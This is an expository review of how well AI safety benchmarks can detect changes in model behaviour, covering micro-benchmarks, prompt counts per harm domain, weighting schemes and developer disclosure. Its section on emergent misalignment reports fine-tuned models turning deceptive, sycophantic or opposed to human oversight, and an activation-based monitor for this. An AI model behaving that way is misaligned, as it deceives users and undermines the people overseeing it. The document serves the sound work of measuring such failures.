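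*How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) tested the first possibility by measuring the smallest difference between two models that a reduced suite could reliably detect, both on the benchmark that supplied the items and on new questions from the same source. For subsets chosen from whole benchmarks, this difference was almost the same on new questions. On MMLU-Pro, it was modestly larger on new questions, and tinyBenchmarks was among the methods with the larger increases. The detectable differences were high everywhere, which was a bigger problem because it meant a reduced suite couldn't reliably rank models with similar scores, even on the benchmark that supplied its items.

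*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) tested how well the methods work on new models. It used results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and reduced each benchmark to 10% of its items. Each of five runs left one family of models, such as Qwen or Llama, out of the data used to choose items and fit the predictions. Almost all the methods did slightly worse on the unfamiliar family than on familiar ones, but the same method had the lowest error in both cases.

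That is encouraging for tests of ability, where models tend to find the same questions hard, but it is weaker evidence for safety tests. A new model family may still learn from similar data and have similar gaps in knowledge, while a change in safety training can introduce a failure that no earlier model had. Suppose a new model fails 50 of a suite's 1,000 probes, and every earlier model passed all 50. A random subset of 30 probes would miss all 50 about 21% of the time.

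A subset chosen to predict earlier models' scores could do worse. If every earlier model passed a probe, the probe doesn't help distinguish those models, so a selection method is likely to drop it. The regression would also predict a pass on the dropped probe, because every earlier model passed it.

The studies of reduced suites aimed to predict a model's overall score or rank, and a subset that predicts these well may still predict scores in individual domains poorly. If 100 items are spread evenly over 20 domains, each domain has only five, so nearly all the information about any one domain comes from earlier models. An evaluator could use such a subset for frequent checks during training, when large changes in the average matter most. Before release, the new model still needs to be tested on the full set of probes for domains with severe harms.

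## Small and large suites compared on the same models

A few prompts can predict a model's average score but miss a change in one domain. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested this by giving 104 models a short question set and a much larger suite. The models came from research on *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning (further training) on a narrow task causes misbehaviour on unrelated prompts. Betley and colleagues (2025) reported the original case, in which GPT-4o learned to write insecure code and then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

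### The short question sets

Betley and colleagues measured emergent misalignment with eight open-ended questions, or 56 in an extended set. A language model judges the answers, and the score is the share it judges misaligned. Many later studies kept this method. For example, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built a monitor that predicts the score from a model's internal activations. They treat the score as ground truth and label a model dangerous when it exceeds 6%. On the eight-question set, a model would exceed that threshold if it gave misaligned answers to one question half the time and never to the other seven.

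Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) criticise such small sets in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*. They found that many studies of emergent misalignment use about 50 questions and some use fewer than ten, which undermines any claim beyond those questions. They consider a lack of variety in wording and scenarios an even more fundamental problem. They ask researchers to justify the number of probes and runs by the size of the effect they claim.

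Sampling more answers to the same questions can't remove the error that comes from the choice of questions. If the misaligned rate varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, that error is 7.1 points with eight questions, 2.7 with 56 and 1.0 with 400.

The score also depends on the judge. When Gupta, Nutter and colleagues re-scored the same answers with different judges and slightly different threshold rules, the misaligned rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on data that was odd but harmless, such as unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.9% of its coherent answers were misaligned. A score near 6% is therefore weak evidence that harmful training data caused the misalignment.

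### How EMERGE measures a change in behaviour

The larger suite, EMERGE, comes from ETH Zürich. Three of its authors also wrote the critique of small question sets, so it isn't an independent test of that critique. EMERGE has 3,202 probes from existing benchmarks, about 400 for each of eight behaviours:

- hallucination
- sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear
- deception
- discrimination
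- dangerous content
- abusive content
- anti-human sentiment, such as opposition to human oversight
- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets, including insecure code and incorrect legal advice, which gave the 104 models. Each model produced ten responses per probe. Two judge models scored every response from 0 to 100 against a rubric for the behaviour, and a score below 30 counted as misaligned. For each behaviour, the researchers then compared the misaligned rates before and after fine-tuning:

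shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means every scored response is now misaligned. If the rate rises from 20% to 40%, the shift is 0.25.

Dividing a change by the remaining room for increase magnifies both the change and its error when the starting rate is high. The original models had misaligned rates of 40% to 70% on the deception probes. For Gemma 4 31B, which started at 70%, an average increase of 12 percentage points became a shift of 0.43.

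Because many of the probes invite bad behaviour, the researchers also trained control models on good answers, in nearly all cases to the same training prompts. The average shift was −0.02 for the controls and 0.23 for the models trained on bad answers, so the probes alone don't explain the increase.

### Identical scores, different behaviour

The short sets were quite accurate at ranking the 104 models by average shift. The table compares the two sets. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the ranking matched EMERGE's exactly.

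| | 8 questions | 56 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the average shift | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Variance in the eight separate shifts left unexplained | 40.5% | 35.8% |

At ten responses per question, the eight-question set takes 80 responses per model, while the full EMERGE suite takes about 32,000. The short set works well for ranking because the eight behaviours tend to get worse together. After the researchers removed differences between datasets, a single dimension accounted for 77.5% of the variation in the shifts.

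The scores are much less informative about which behaviours changed. Domingues and colleagues examined 1,317 pairs of models with identical scores on the eight questions. For each pair, they found the behaviour on which the two models' shifts differed most, and the median of these differences was 0.28. Comparing a model with itself on different random resamples of the probes gave only 0.07. In 68% of the pairs, the shifts differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

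A model could also change and still score zero on the eight questions. Models trained on insecure code averaged 0%, but EMERGE found an average shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Models trained on wrong answers to mathematics problems also scored 0%, but EMERGE found a shift of 0.31 in deception. The comparison is weakened because nobody gave the eight questions to the original models, so those scores show only the level after fine-tuning, while the shifts measure change from the starting point.

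Deception showed the largest difference in 63% of the pairs that differed by more than 0.20, and it is hard to measure. All 400 deception probes come from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict facts they have been given. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues had criticised MASK because its role-play scenarios blur the line between deception and following instructions. But deception can't account for the whole result, because another behaviour showed the largest difference in the other 37% of those pairs. This means at least a quarter of all the pairs with identical scores differed by more than 0.20 on something other than deception.

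### How 400 probes became 23

Emergent misalignment is misbehaviour outside the subject of the training data, so Domingues and colleagues removed every probe on a subject that appeared in even one training example. GPT-5 assigned each probe to one of 14 subjects, such as science or politics, or to none, and the researchers checked the labels by hand.

This rule removed few probes for most datasets, but one dataset of hallucinated answers included examples on all 14 subjects. Only three of its 4,992 examples were about careers, but that was enough to remove the career probes. Of the 400 hallucination probes, only the 23 with no clear subject remained. The table shows how many probes were left for five of the behaviours.

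| Training data | Hallucination | Sycophancy | Deception | Discrimination | CBRN | Behaviours in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 399 | 8 |
| Incorrect science | 378 | 381 | 397 | 400 | 49 | 7 |
| Sycophantic answers | 28 | 71 | 226 | 400 | 2 | 5 |
| Hallucinated answers | 23 | 16 | 207 | 400 | 1 | 5 |

The researchers excluded behaviours with fewer than 100 probes from the average because their rates would be too noisy. At a misaligned rate of 50%, if the model answers each probe the same way every time, the standard error is 5 points for 100 probes and 10.4 points for 23. They also excluded any behaviour the training data taught directly, such as hallucination here. They used the 23 remaining probes only as a rough check that the training had worked.

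The average shift depends on which behaviours it includes. The averages for the hallucination and sycophancy datasets cover the same five of the eight behaviours and exclude CBRN, which had the smallest shifts. Averaging each behaviour's mean shift across the study gives 0.21 for all eight behaviours and 0.26 for those five. Domingues and colleagues point out that these two datasets had more than twice the average shift of the incorrect-finance dataset but scored lower on the eight questions. The different lists of behaviours explain only part of that twofold gap, because they change the average by only about 20%.

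### Errors that the intervals leave out

EMERGE reports very narrow 95% intervals, such as 0.213 to 0.225 for the average shift in Gemma 3 12B. Domingues and colleagues calculated this interval by resampling the probes, so it covers only the error from the choice of probes. They trained each combination of model and dataset once, and a second run with a different random seed could produce a model that behaves differently. An evaluator who wants to compare training methods, rather than particular trained models, needs several runs of each method.

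The intervals also leave out errors by the judges. One person labelled 425 responses, with difficult cases deliberately over-represented. Each judge's agreement with these labels averaged about 0.6 on *Cohen's kappa*, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For deception, the two judges scored 0.44 and 0.36, and for CBRN both scored 0.30. These per-behaviour figures are rough because each rests on about 22 responses. The judges agreed more with each other, at 0.80 across all the responses, but this isn't directly comparable because the human-labelled sample was harder.

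Another problem with the hallucination results is that, for six of the eight models, the published shift lies outside its own 95% interval. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, has a shift of 0.406 and an interval of 0.435 to 0.463. This may be because the estimates and the intervals cover different selections of datasets. The intervals for the average shift don't have this problem.

### More probes or different probes

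EMERGE has more probes than the short sets, its probes target named behaviours, and its results include a separate figure for each behaviour. Domingues and colleagues attribute the differences in results to the questions, because they used the same judges and threshold throughout. However, each behaviour in EMERGE has its own rubric, which could change the results even for identical responses.

In the two short sets, increasing the number of questions from eight to 56 reduced the unexplained variance only from 40.5% to 35.8%. If the part due to the choice of questions is inversely proportional to their number, about 35% would remain however many similar questions were added. This is a rough extrapolation, because the extra 48 questions may differ in kind from the original eight.

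Part of that remainder comes from reporting a single number. Judging by the 77.5% of variation that one dimension accounts for, even the best single summary of the eight shifts would leave about 22% unexplained. The 77.5% comes from a slightly different calculation, but it suggests that much of the short sets' disadvantage would remain even with perfect questions if the results were still reported as one overall score.

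The number of probes still matters when the evaluator reports each behaviour separately. Resampling produced a median largest difference of 0.07 with about 400 probes per behaviour. With 50, the median would be about 0.20, so chance alone would produce differences as large as the threshold used to compare the pairs of models.

Two large sets of probes for the same behaviour can give different results. EMERGE's sycophancy probes include 132 in which the user challenges a correct answer, always with the words "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Fine-tuning shifted responses by an average of 0.005 on these probes, compared with 0.25 on 134 political questions in which the user stated an affiliation. An evaluator who used only the first set would have concluded that fine-tuning had almost no effect on sycophancy.

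Researchers could separate these effects by drawing eight probes at random from EMERGE, one for each behaviour, and comparing their average with the score on the original eight questions. They could then repeat the comparison with more probes of both kinds. If the targeted probes predicted the shifts better at every size, the advantage would come from their content.

### Probes that can't detect a change

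Extra probes help detect a change only if they exercise the behaviour that changed. Yadav (2026), in *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, tested this with customer-service agents, which are language models that use software tools to help customers. A model read an airline's policy, extracted 30 requirements and wrote three scenarios for each, 90 in all. Yadav then introduced seven defects into the agent, one at a time, and counted each as detected if the pass rate fell by more than 10 points and the 95% interval for the change excluded zero.

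If a suite has N scenarios, and the intact agent passes b of those that a defect can affect, the defect can lower the pass rate by at most

b/N

Twelve of the 90 scenarios required the tool for cancelling reservations, and the intact agent passed eight of them. Removing the tool could therefore lower the overall pass rate by at most 8.9 points, which is below the detection threshold. The table shows four of the defects, and the pass rate in its last column covers only the scenarios that Yadav had identified in advance as relevant.

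| Defect | Relevant scenarios | Largest possible drop | Drop in the whole suite | Drop in relevant scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy clause deleted | 0 of 90 | 0 points | 4 points | No data |
| Cancellation tool removed | 12 of 90 | 9 points | 8 points | 67 points |
| Agent always transfers the customer to a human | 9 of 90 | 10 points | 14 points | 11 points |
| Policy cut to its first 40% | 51 of 90 | 49 points | 2 points | 8 points |

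Adding 90 more scenarios in the same proportions would leave the limit for the missing tool at 8.9 points, while adding 90 that never use the tool would halve it to 4.4. Similarly, if 2% of a safety suite's probes are about weapons, failing all of them adds only 2 points to a model's pooled failure rate.

The limit holds only if the relevant scenarios are identified correctly. The instruction to transfer every customer affected conversations that had nothing to do with transfers, so the pass rate fell by more than the limit. The 90 scenarios detected only that defect, and a separate set of 50 handwritten tasks detected none. Removing the cancellation tool made the agent fail all three handwritten tasks that needed the tool and that it had previously passed, but total passes still rose from 25 to 27 because the agent passed more of the other tasks by chance.

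Unlike the EMERGE comparison, this study varied size and content separately. Yadav drew 20 random subsets of 50 scenarios from the generated suite. The forced transfers lowered the pass rate by about 15 points on average, similar to the drop in the full suite, but the defect counted as detected in at most half of the subsets. Detection was less reliable only because there were fewer scenarios, since the kind of scenario stayed the same.

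Yadav also compared suites of 30 scenarios with different content. The 30 routine scenarios detected none of the seven defects. Of 20 random mixtures that included unusual and difficult requests, five detected the forced transfers. The mixtures also covered different policy requirements, so the type of request may not explain the whole improvement.

These results come from a small pilot. Yadav tested one example of each defect on the airline agent and ran each scenario once, with the same model as agent, simulated customer and judge. The results also depend on the threshold. With a 10-point threshold, four of the five defects with identifiable scenarios could cause a drop of at most 10 points. With a 5-point threshold, only the deleted clause was limited to a drop within the threshold, but the suite still didn't detect the missing tool because the interval for the whole-suite drop included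 zero.

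## What published safety suites cover

To work out the largest change a suite could show in one domain, a reader needs to know how many of its prompts belong to that domain. Researchers can count the prompts in each domain of a published suite, and check which harms have none, without running a model. These counts show what the suite was designed to cover but not how often any model fails, so researchers have to assume a failure rate to calculate statistical power.

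### Prompts per domain

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a suite with 12,000 prompts in its official test set, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards. *SoSBench* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) has 3,000 requests for dangerous scientific help, 500 in each of six subjects such as chemistry and pharmacology, and a 300-prompt subset called SoSBench-Lite. MedHarm, introduced in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026), covers only medicine, with 110 prompts in each of ten categories such as drug interactions and covert poisoning. The Aymara matrix, used in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, has 25 prompts in each of its ten domains.

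Two earlier suites put more emphasis on breadth. *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) has 5,694 prompts covering 314 narrow risks from government regulations and company policies, grouped into 45 broader categories. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) has ten prompts for each of 44 categories.

The table shows what each design can establish about a single domain. The upper bound is the one-sided 95% bound on the failure rate when the model has no failures in the test. The minimum detectable difference applies when comparing a model that fails 10% of the time with a worse one, with 80% power and a two-sided 5% test that ignores pairing. Both columns assume independent prompts with one response each.

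| Suite | Domains | Total prompts | Prompts per domain | Upper bound after a clean result | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate, official set | 12 | 12,000 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 4 points |
| SoSBench | 6 | 3,000 | 500 | 0.6% | 6 points |
| AIR-Bench 2024, broad categories | 45 | 5,694 | about 127 | 2.3% | 13 points |
| MedHarm | 10 | 1,100 | 110 | 2.7% | 14 points |
| SoSBench-Lite | 6 | 300 | 50 | 5.8% | 23 points |
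| Aymara matrix | 10 | 250 | 25 | 11% | 34 points |
| AIR-Bench 2024, narrow risks | 314 | 5,694 | about 18 | 15% | 42 points |
| SORRY-Bench | 44 | 440 | 10 | 26% | 58 points |

The differences in the last two rows are rough because the formula assumes larger samples. Every model answers the same prompts, so a paired analysis would detect smaller differences in every row. If two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the detectable differences shrink by roughly 30%.

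A domain can have many prompts that don't measure what its name suggests. AILuminate's "specialized advice" hazard combines health, law, finance and elections, so each would have about 250 of the roughly 1,000 prompts if they are split equally. A response generally passes if it refuses or includes a disclaimer, whether or not the advice is correct, so even 1,000 such prompts can't measure how often a model gives wrong medical advice.

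Outsiders also have fewer AILuminate prompts to work with. MLCommons keeps the official set secret so that developers can't tune their models to it. It publishes a tenth of a separate practice set and provides the rest on request. The public part has 1,200 prompts, or about 100 per hazard, which raises the minimum detectable difference from 4 points to 15.

#### What small domains can show

MedHarm has enough prompts to separate many models overall, but too few to rank the weak areas of a model that rarely fails. GPT-5.3 gave unsafe responses to 0.2% of the 1,100 prompts, or two, and GPT-5.5 to 4.1%, or about 45. Li, Sun and colleagues name drug interactions and euthanasia or suicide as GPT-5.3's most vulnerable areas, which probably means one failure in each. For a category of 110 prompts, the 95% Wilson interval is 0.2% to 5.0% with one failure and 0% to 3.4% with none. These intervals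 overlap so much that the two areas may be no worse than the other eight. For other models, the paper names weak areas, such as fetal harm, that are not in its list of ten categories, so it is unclear how many prompts they contain.

SoSBench-Lite gives nearly the same results as the full suite across models, with a correlation of 0.997. Much of this agreement is expected when models differ widely. If their true failure rates had a standard deviation of 20 points, even a random set of 300 prompts would give a correlation of about 0.99. The standard error for a single subject with 50 prompts can be as high as 7 points, so the correlation doesn't help much in comparing two similar models on pharmacology.

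The failure rates on SoSBench are also high partly by design. Jiang and colleagues tested candidate prompts on three small models and kept only those that seemed able to draw a harmful answer from at least one. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, both older models, gave harmful responses to 50.3% and 84.9% of the final prompts, respectively.

#### Rewritten prompts

The counts for AIR-Bench overstate its depth because many of its prompts are rewrites of others. Zeng and colleagues started with five to ten prompts for each narrow risk. They rewrote these in uncommon dialects and with appeals to authority, for example by citing "numerous cybersecurity experts". The total of 5,694 is exactly three times 1,898, which suggests that each original has two rewrites and that each narrow risk has about six originals. If the intraclass correlation between an original and its rewrites is 0.5, the 18 prompts for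 each narrow risk give about as much information as nine independent ones.

Zeng and colleagues found that models generally refused requests about eating disorders or suicide more often than requests about cutting. All 22 models answered the same small group of prompts. If the original prompts about cutting happened to be milder, every model would show the same pattern, and testing more models would not correct it.

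Xie and colleagues made 20 rewrites of every SORRY-Bench prompt, including slang, misspellings, translations and ciphers. Each category therefore has 210 prompts, but they come from only ten originals. If results for versions of the same original have a correlation of 0.5, the 210 prompts give about as much information as 19 independent ones. The rewrites are useful instead for testing whether a model still refuses when the wording changes, and Xie and colleagues found that models often don't.

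### Kaur's audit of eight suites

Kaur calculated whether eight widely used suites could detect that a new model had halved an older model's failure rate. If the older model's rate is 1%, the power to detect this ranges from 15% for XSTest, which has 250 prompts, to 59% for a 2,100-question version of SafetyBench. XSTest uses safe requests to test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test, so neither measures harmful responses. Kaur includes them because people cite all eight suites to support the same kind of claim about deployment. HarmBench, which has 400 harmful requests, has a power of 19%.

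If the older rate is 8%, half of the suites have adequate power. The usual formula gives about 435 prompts per model for detecting a fall from 8% to 4% with a one-sided test, so HarmBench has slightly too few. The 8% comes from a 2022 study of older models, and Kaur describes the assumed rates as defensible rather than authoritative.

Kaur's calculation treats the two models' results as independent, so it understates power when an evaluator gives both models the same prompts. If the models' scores had a correlation of 0.5, AdvBench's power at a 1% rate would rise from 23% to about 36%, and the SafetyBench version's from 59% to just over 80%.

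The calculation uses each suite's total number of prompts, so it overstates the power to detect changes within a single domain. The SafetyBench version has 300 questions in each of seven categories. Within one category, the power to detect a halved rate is only about 17% if the older rate is 1%, and 66% if it is 8%.

#### Distance from ordinary prompts

Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of chatbot conversations, and found almost the same gap by two methods. One method compared words, and the other compared *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a neural network produces to represent meaning. Average similarity was 0.18 or 0.19 within the benchmarks, but only about 0.06 between benchmark prompts and user queries. On another measure, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so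 they don't represent what users ask in the same way.

This distance can't show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks, because most people in LMSYS-Chat-1M were using a chatbot in ordinary ways, and a good collection of attacks should look different from ordinary use. Testing that would require a large public collection of real attacks, which Kaur couldn't find and considers a higher priority than larger benchmarks. The distance also doesn't measure differences in failure rates, because two requests can use similar words and get very different responses, or look unrelated but exploit the same weakness.

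The prompts within each benchmark are very similar, so the effective number of prompts may be smaller than the actual number. But the design effect depends on whether a model that fails one prompt also tends to fail similar ones, which can't be determined from text similarity alone.

### Harms with few or no prompts

Large suites built from many sources can still miss whole categories. Before writing AIR-Bench, Zeng and colleagues mapped three earlier suites onto their own 45 broad categories. HarmBench covered 12, HEx-PHI covered 23 and SALAD-Bench, which combines eight other collections, covered 32. None of the three covered automated decision-making, such as approving a loan, although European, American and Chinese rules all address it.

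Safety datasets also emphasise the same topics. Xie and colleagues sorted the prompts from ten earlier datasets into their 44 categories and found that self-harm appeared about a third as often as fraud or sexual content. Pooling the ten datasets would therefore preserve the imbalance.

#### Benchmarks and the EU's list of risks

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared 194,955 questions from six benchmarks with the Code of Practice for the EU AI Act, which sets out what developers of the most powerful general-purpose models should assess. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each question with any of 13 capabilities and nine behavioural tendencies that the question tested. The table shows some of the counts.

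| Capability or tendency | Questions | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 104,640 | MMLU |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | BBQ |
| Misalignment with human intent | 813 | MMLU |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | MMLU |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge | 17 | MMLU |
| Autonomy | 5 | MMLU |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | None |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | None |
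| Automated AI research | 0 | None |

The large counts overstate coverage. MMLU is a general knowledge test, but the judge treated most of its questions as tests of hallucination because a model could answer them wrongly. TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to provoke false statements, contributed only 738. Most of the 813 questions on misalignment test knowledge of ethical theories, not whether a model acts on a user's intentions. Prandi and colleagues still count all 813 towards the risk of losing control of AI, where they make up 96% of the 844 questions.

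The small counts may also be unreliable. The researchers checked the judge against human labels on 597 questions and found good agreement, but a sample that size would probably include none of the 17 questions on weapons. If the judge wrongly applied a label to one question in 10,000, about 19 questions in the full collection would wrongly carry that label.

The labels for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult expert-written questions, suggest a larger labelling problem. The judge labelled 1,852 of the questions as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, 1,852 as tests of hallucination and 1,855 as tests of unreliability, so it may have given most of the questions the same three labels. Prandi and colleagues instead take the first figure as a sign that the benchmark gives high priority to the risk of harmful use.

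The choice of benchmarks also contributes to the gaps. Most of the six test ability or knowledge, and the researchers left out SecureBio, a biosecurity benchmark, even though their survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic use it. The study is good evidence that a huge general collection can contain almost nothing on severe risks, but weaker evidence that developers don't test for those risks, since they may use specialised or private evaluations.

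#### Clusters of similar prompts

Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, compared five safety suites without relying on their official categories. They converted the prompts into embeddings, reduced these to two dimensions and grouped nearby points. This produced six clusters, and different suites were concentrated in different clusters. For example, GretelAI's prompts were mainly about privacy, while WildGuardMix had a greater emphasis on self-harm.

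The clusters were moderately separated, with a *silhouette score* of 0.47. This score compares each point's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the nearest other cluster, and the best possible value is 1. The number of clusters, six, also depends on the method. A similar analysis by Ghosh and colleagues used 13 clusters for AILuminate's prompts alone.

Style may explain some of the differences. The median prompt was 55 to 136 characters long in three of the suites and over 700 in the other two, and Bennion and colleagues acknowledge that length could affect the results. Six clusters are also too coarse to reveal a missing harm, because a suite could have prompts in every cluster and still have none about nerve gas.

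A safety suite's documentation can help show what the suite covers, but most suites don't state which risks they leave out. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 72 do. It also found that 170 of the 210 test only risks that researchers had already identified.

### How much each harm should count

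Some harms come up far more often than others in real use. Yu and colleagues therefore propose multiplying each category's failure rate by its prevalence, the share of real requests that fall into it:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The published example uses Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, with refusal rates from AIR-Bench's risk categories and prevalence from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The table shows the published estimates as failures per 100,000 requests, alongside the values from the formula.

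| Category | Requests not refused | Prevalence | Published estimate | Value from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 1 | 1 |
| Hate or toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 7 | 7 |
| Violence or extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 1,150 | 153 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 120 | 901 |

The last two published estimates don't follow from the formula, but they would be roughly right if swapped. With the corrected values, sexual content rather than violence produces the most failures. Yu and colleagues' main argument still holds, because failure rates that differ by a factor of nine become frequencies that differ by a factor of about 800.

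Even the corrected values are rough. AIR-Bench gives ambiguous responses a half score and counts only clear refusals, so "not refused" includes some harmless answers. The formula also assumes that the model fails as often on real requests as on the benchmark's prompts, which researchers wrote to provoke failures. Sampling error adds more uncertainty. If the self-harm category had the average 127 prompts, a 2.2% rate would mean about three failures, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.8% to 6.7%.

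#### Prevalence, balance and severity

Prevalence weights suit an evaluator who wants to know how often users will receive a harmful response. But sexual content accounts for 85% of the 1,062 failures per 100,000 requests across the four categories in the table. If the model stopped refusing self-harm requests altogether, the total would rise by only 49, or less than 5%, so a developer who watched only the total could easily overlook this disastrous change.

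Xie and colleagues argue for balanced coverage because failures in neglected categories such as self-harm can be as serious as failures in common ones, so each category needs enough prompts to reveal them. Even with balanced coverage, the overall score depends on how a suite defines its categories. Equally weighted averages over SORRY-Bench's 44 categories and AILuminate's 12 would differ even for the same model and the same behaviour.

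Severity weights reflect how much damage each kind of failure does. Under the formula's values, one self-harm failure would have to be about 820 times as harmful as one sexual-content failure for the two categories to contribute equally to expected harm. Reasonable people could disagree about whether it is. Existing suites provide little guidance. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. MedHarm labels 451 prompts as critical risk, 450 as high, 162 as medium and 37 as low, but does not specify how many medium-risk failures equal a critical one.

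These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the number of prompts in a category doesn't have to determine its weight in a summary. An evaluator can include enough prompts to report each category separately, then weight the published results by prevalence and severity to calculate totals. Readers can apply other weights to the same data. But if a suite has only ten self-harm prompts because self-harm requests are rare, reweighting can't make the self-harm result precise.

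### What developers run and disclose

Anthropic has two tools, Petri for searching across many behaviours and Bloom for measuring one behaviour in depth. Bloom's published results use 300 conversations for each pairing of model and behaviour, which is more than the number of prompts MedHarm has in each category and less than the number SoSBench has in each subject. If the conversations were independent and none showed the behaviour, the upper bound on its rate would be 1.0%. With independent conversations and the first table's assumptions, the minimum detectable difference would be about 8 points.

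A report on an adaptive search needs different counts from a report on a fixed suite. Kaur counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, so a second trial must start again with a different operator or random seed and no information from the first. A report on a tool like Petri should therefore give the number of separate searches for each behaviour, not the number of messages.

Academic suites usually publish their counts per domain, but developers' safety reports have been much less open. Kaur did a preliminary review of nine documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, published between 2023 and May 2025. Only one result came with both the exact number of harmful cases and the exact number tested. None of the documents reported the correlation between related prompts. The review doesn't cover safety reports for 2026 models, so it can't show whether disclosure has since improved.

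Kaur proposes a template with 22 entries, which developers would complete for each model and category of harm. The entries include the number of prompts, responses per prompt and failures, the correlation between related prompts, and the smallest detectable effect. Kaur says that completing the template is largely a matter of reporting. But many laboratories would need to run new experiments to fill in some entries, such as how often a test detects the dangerous behaviour in a model known to have it.
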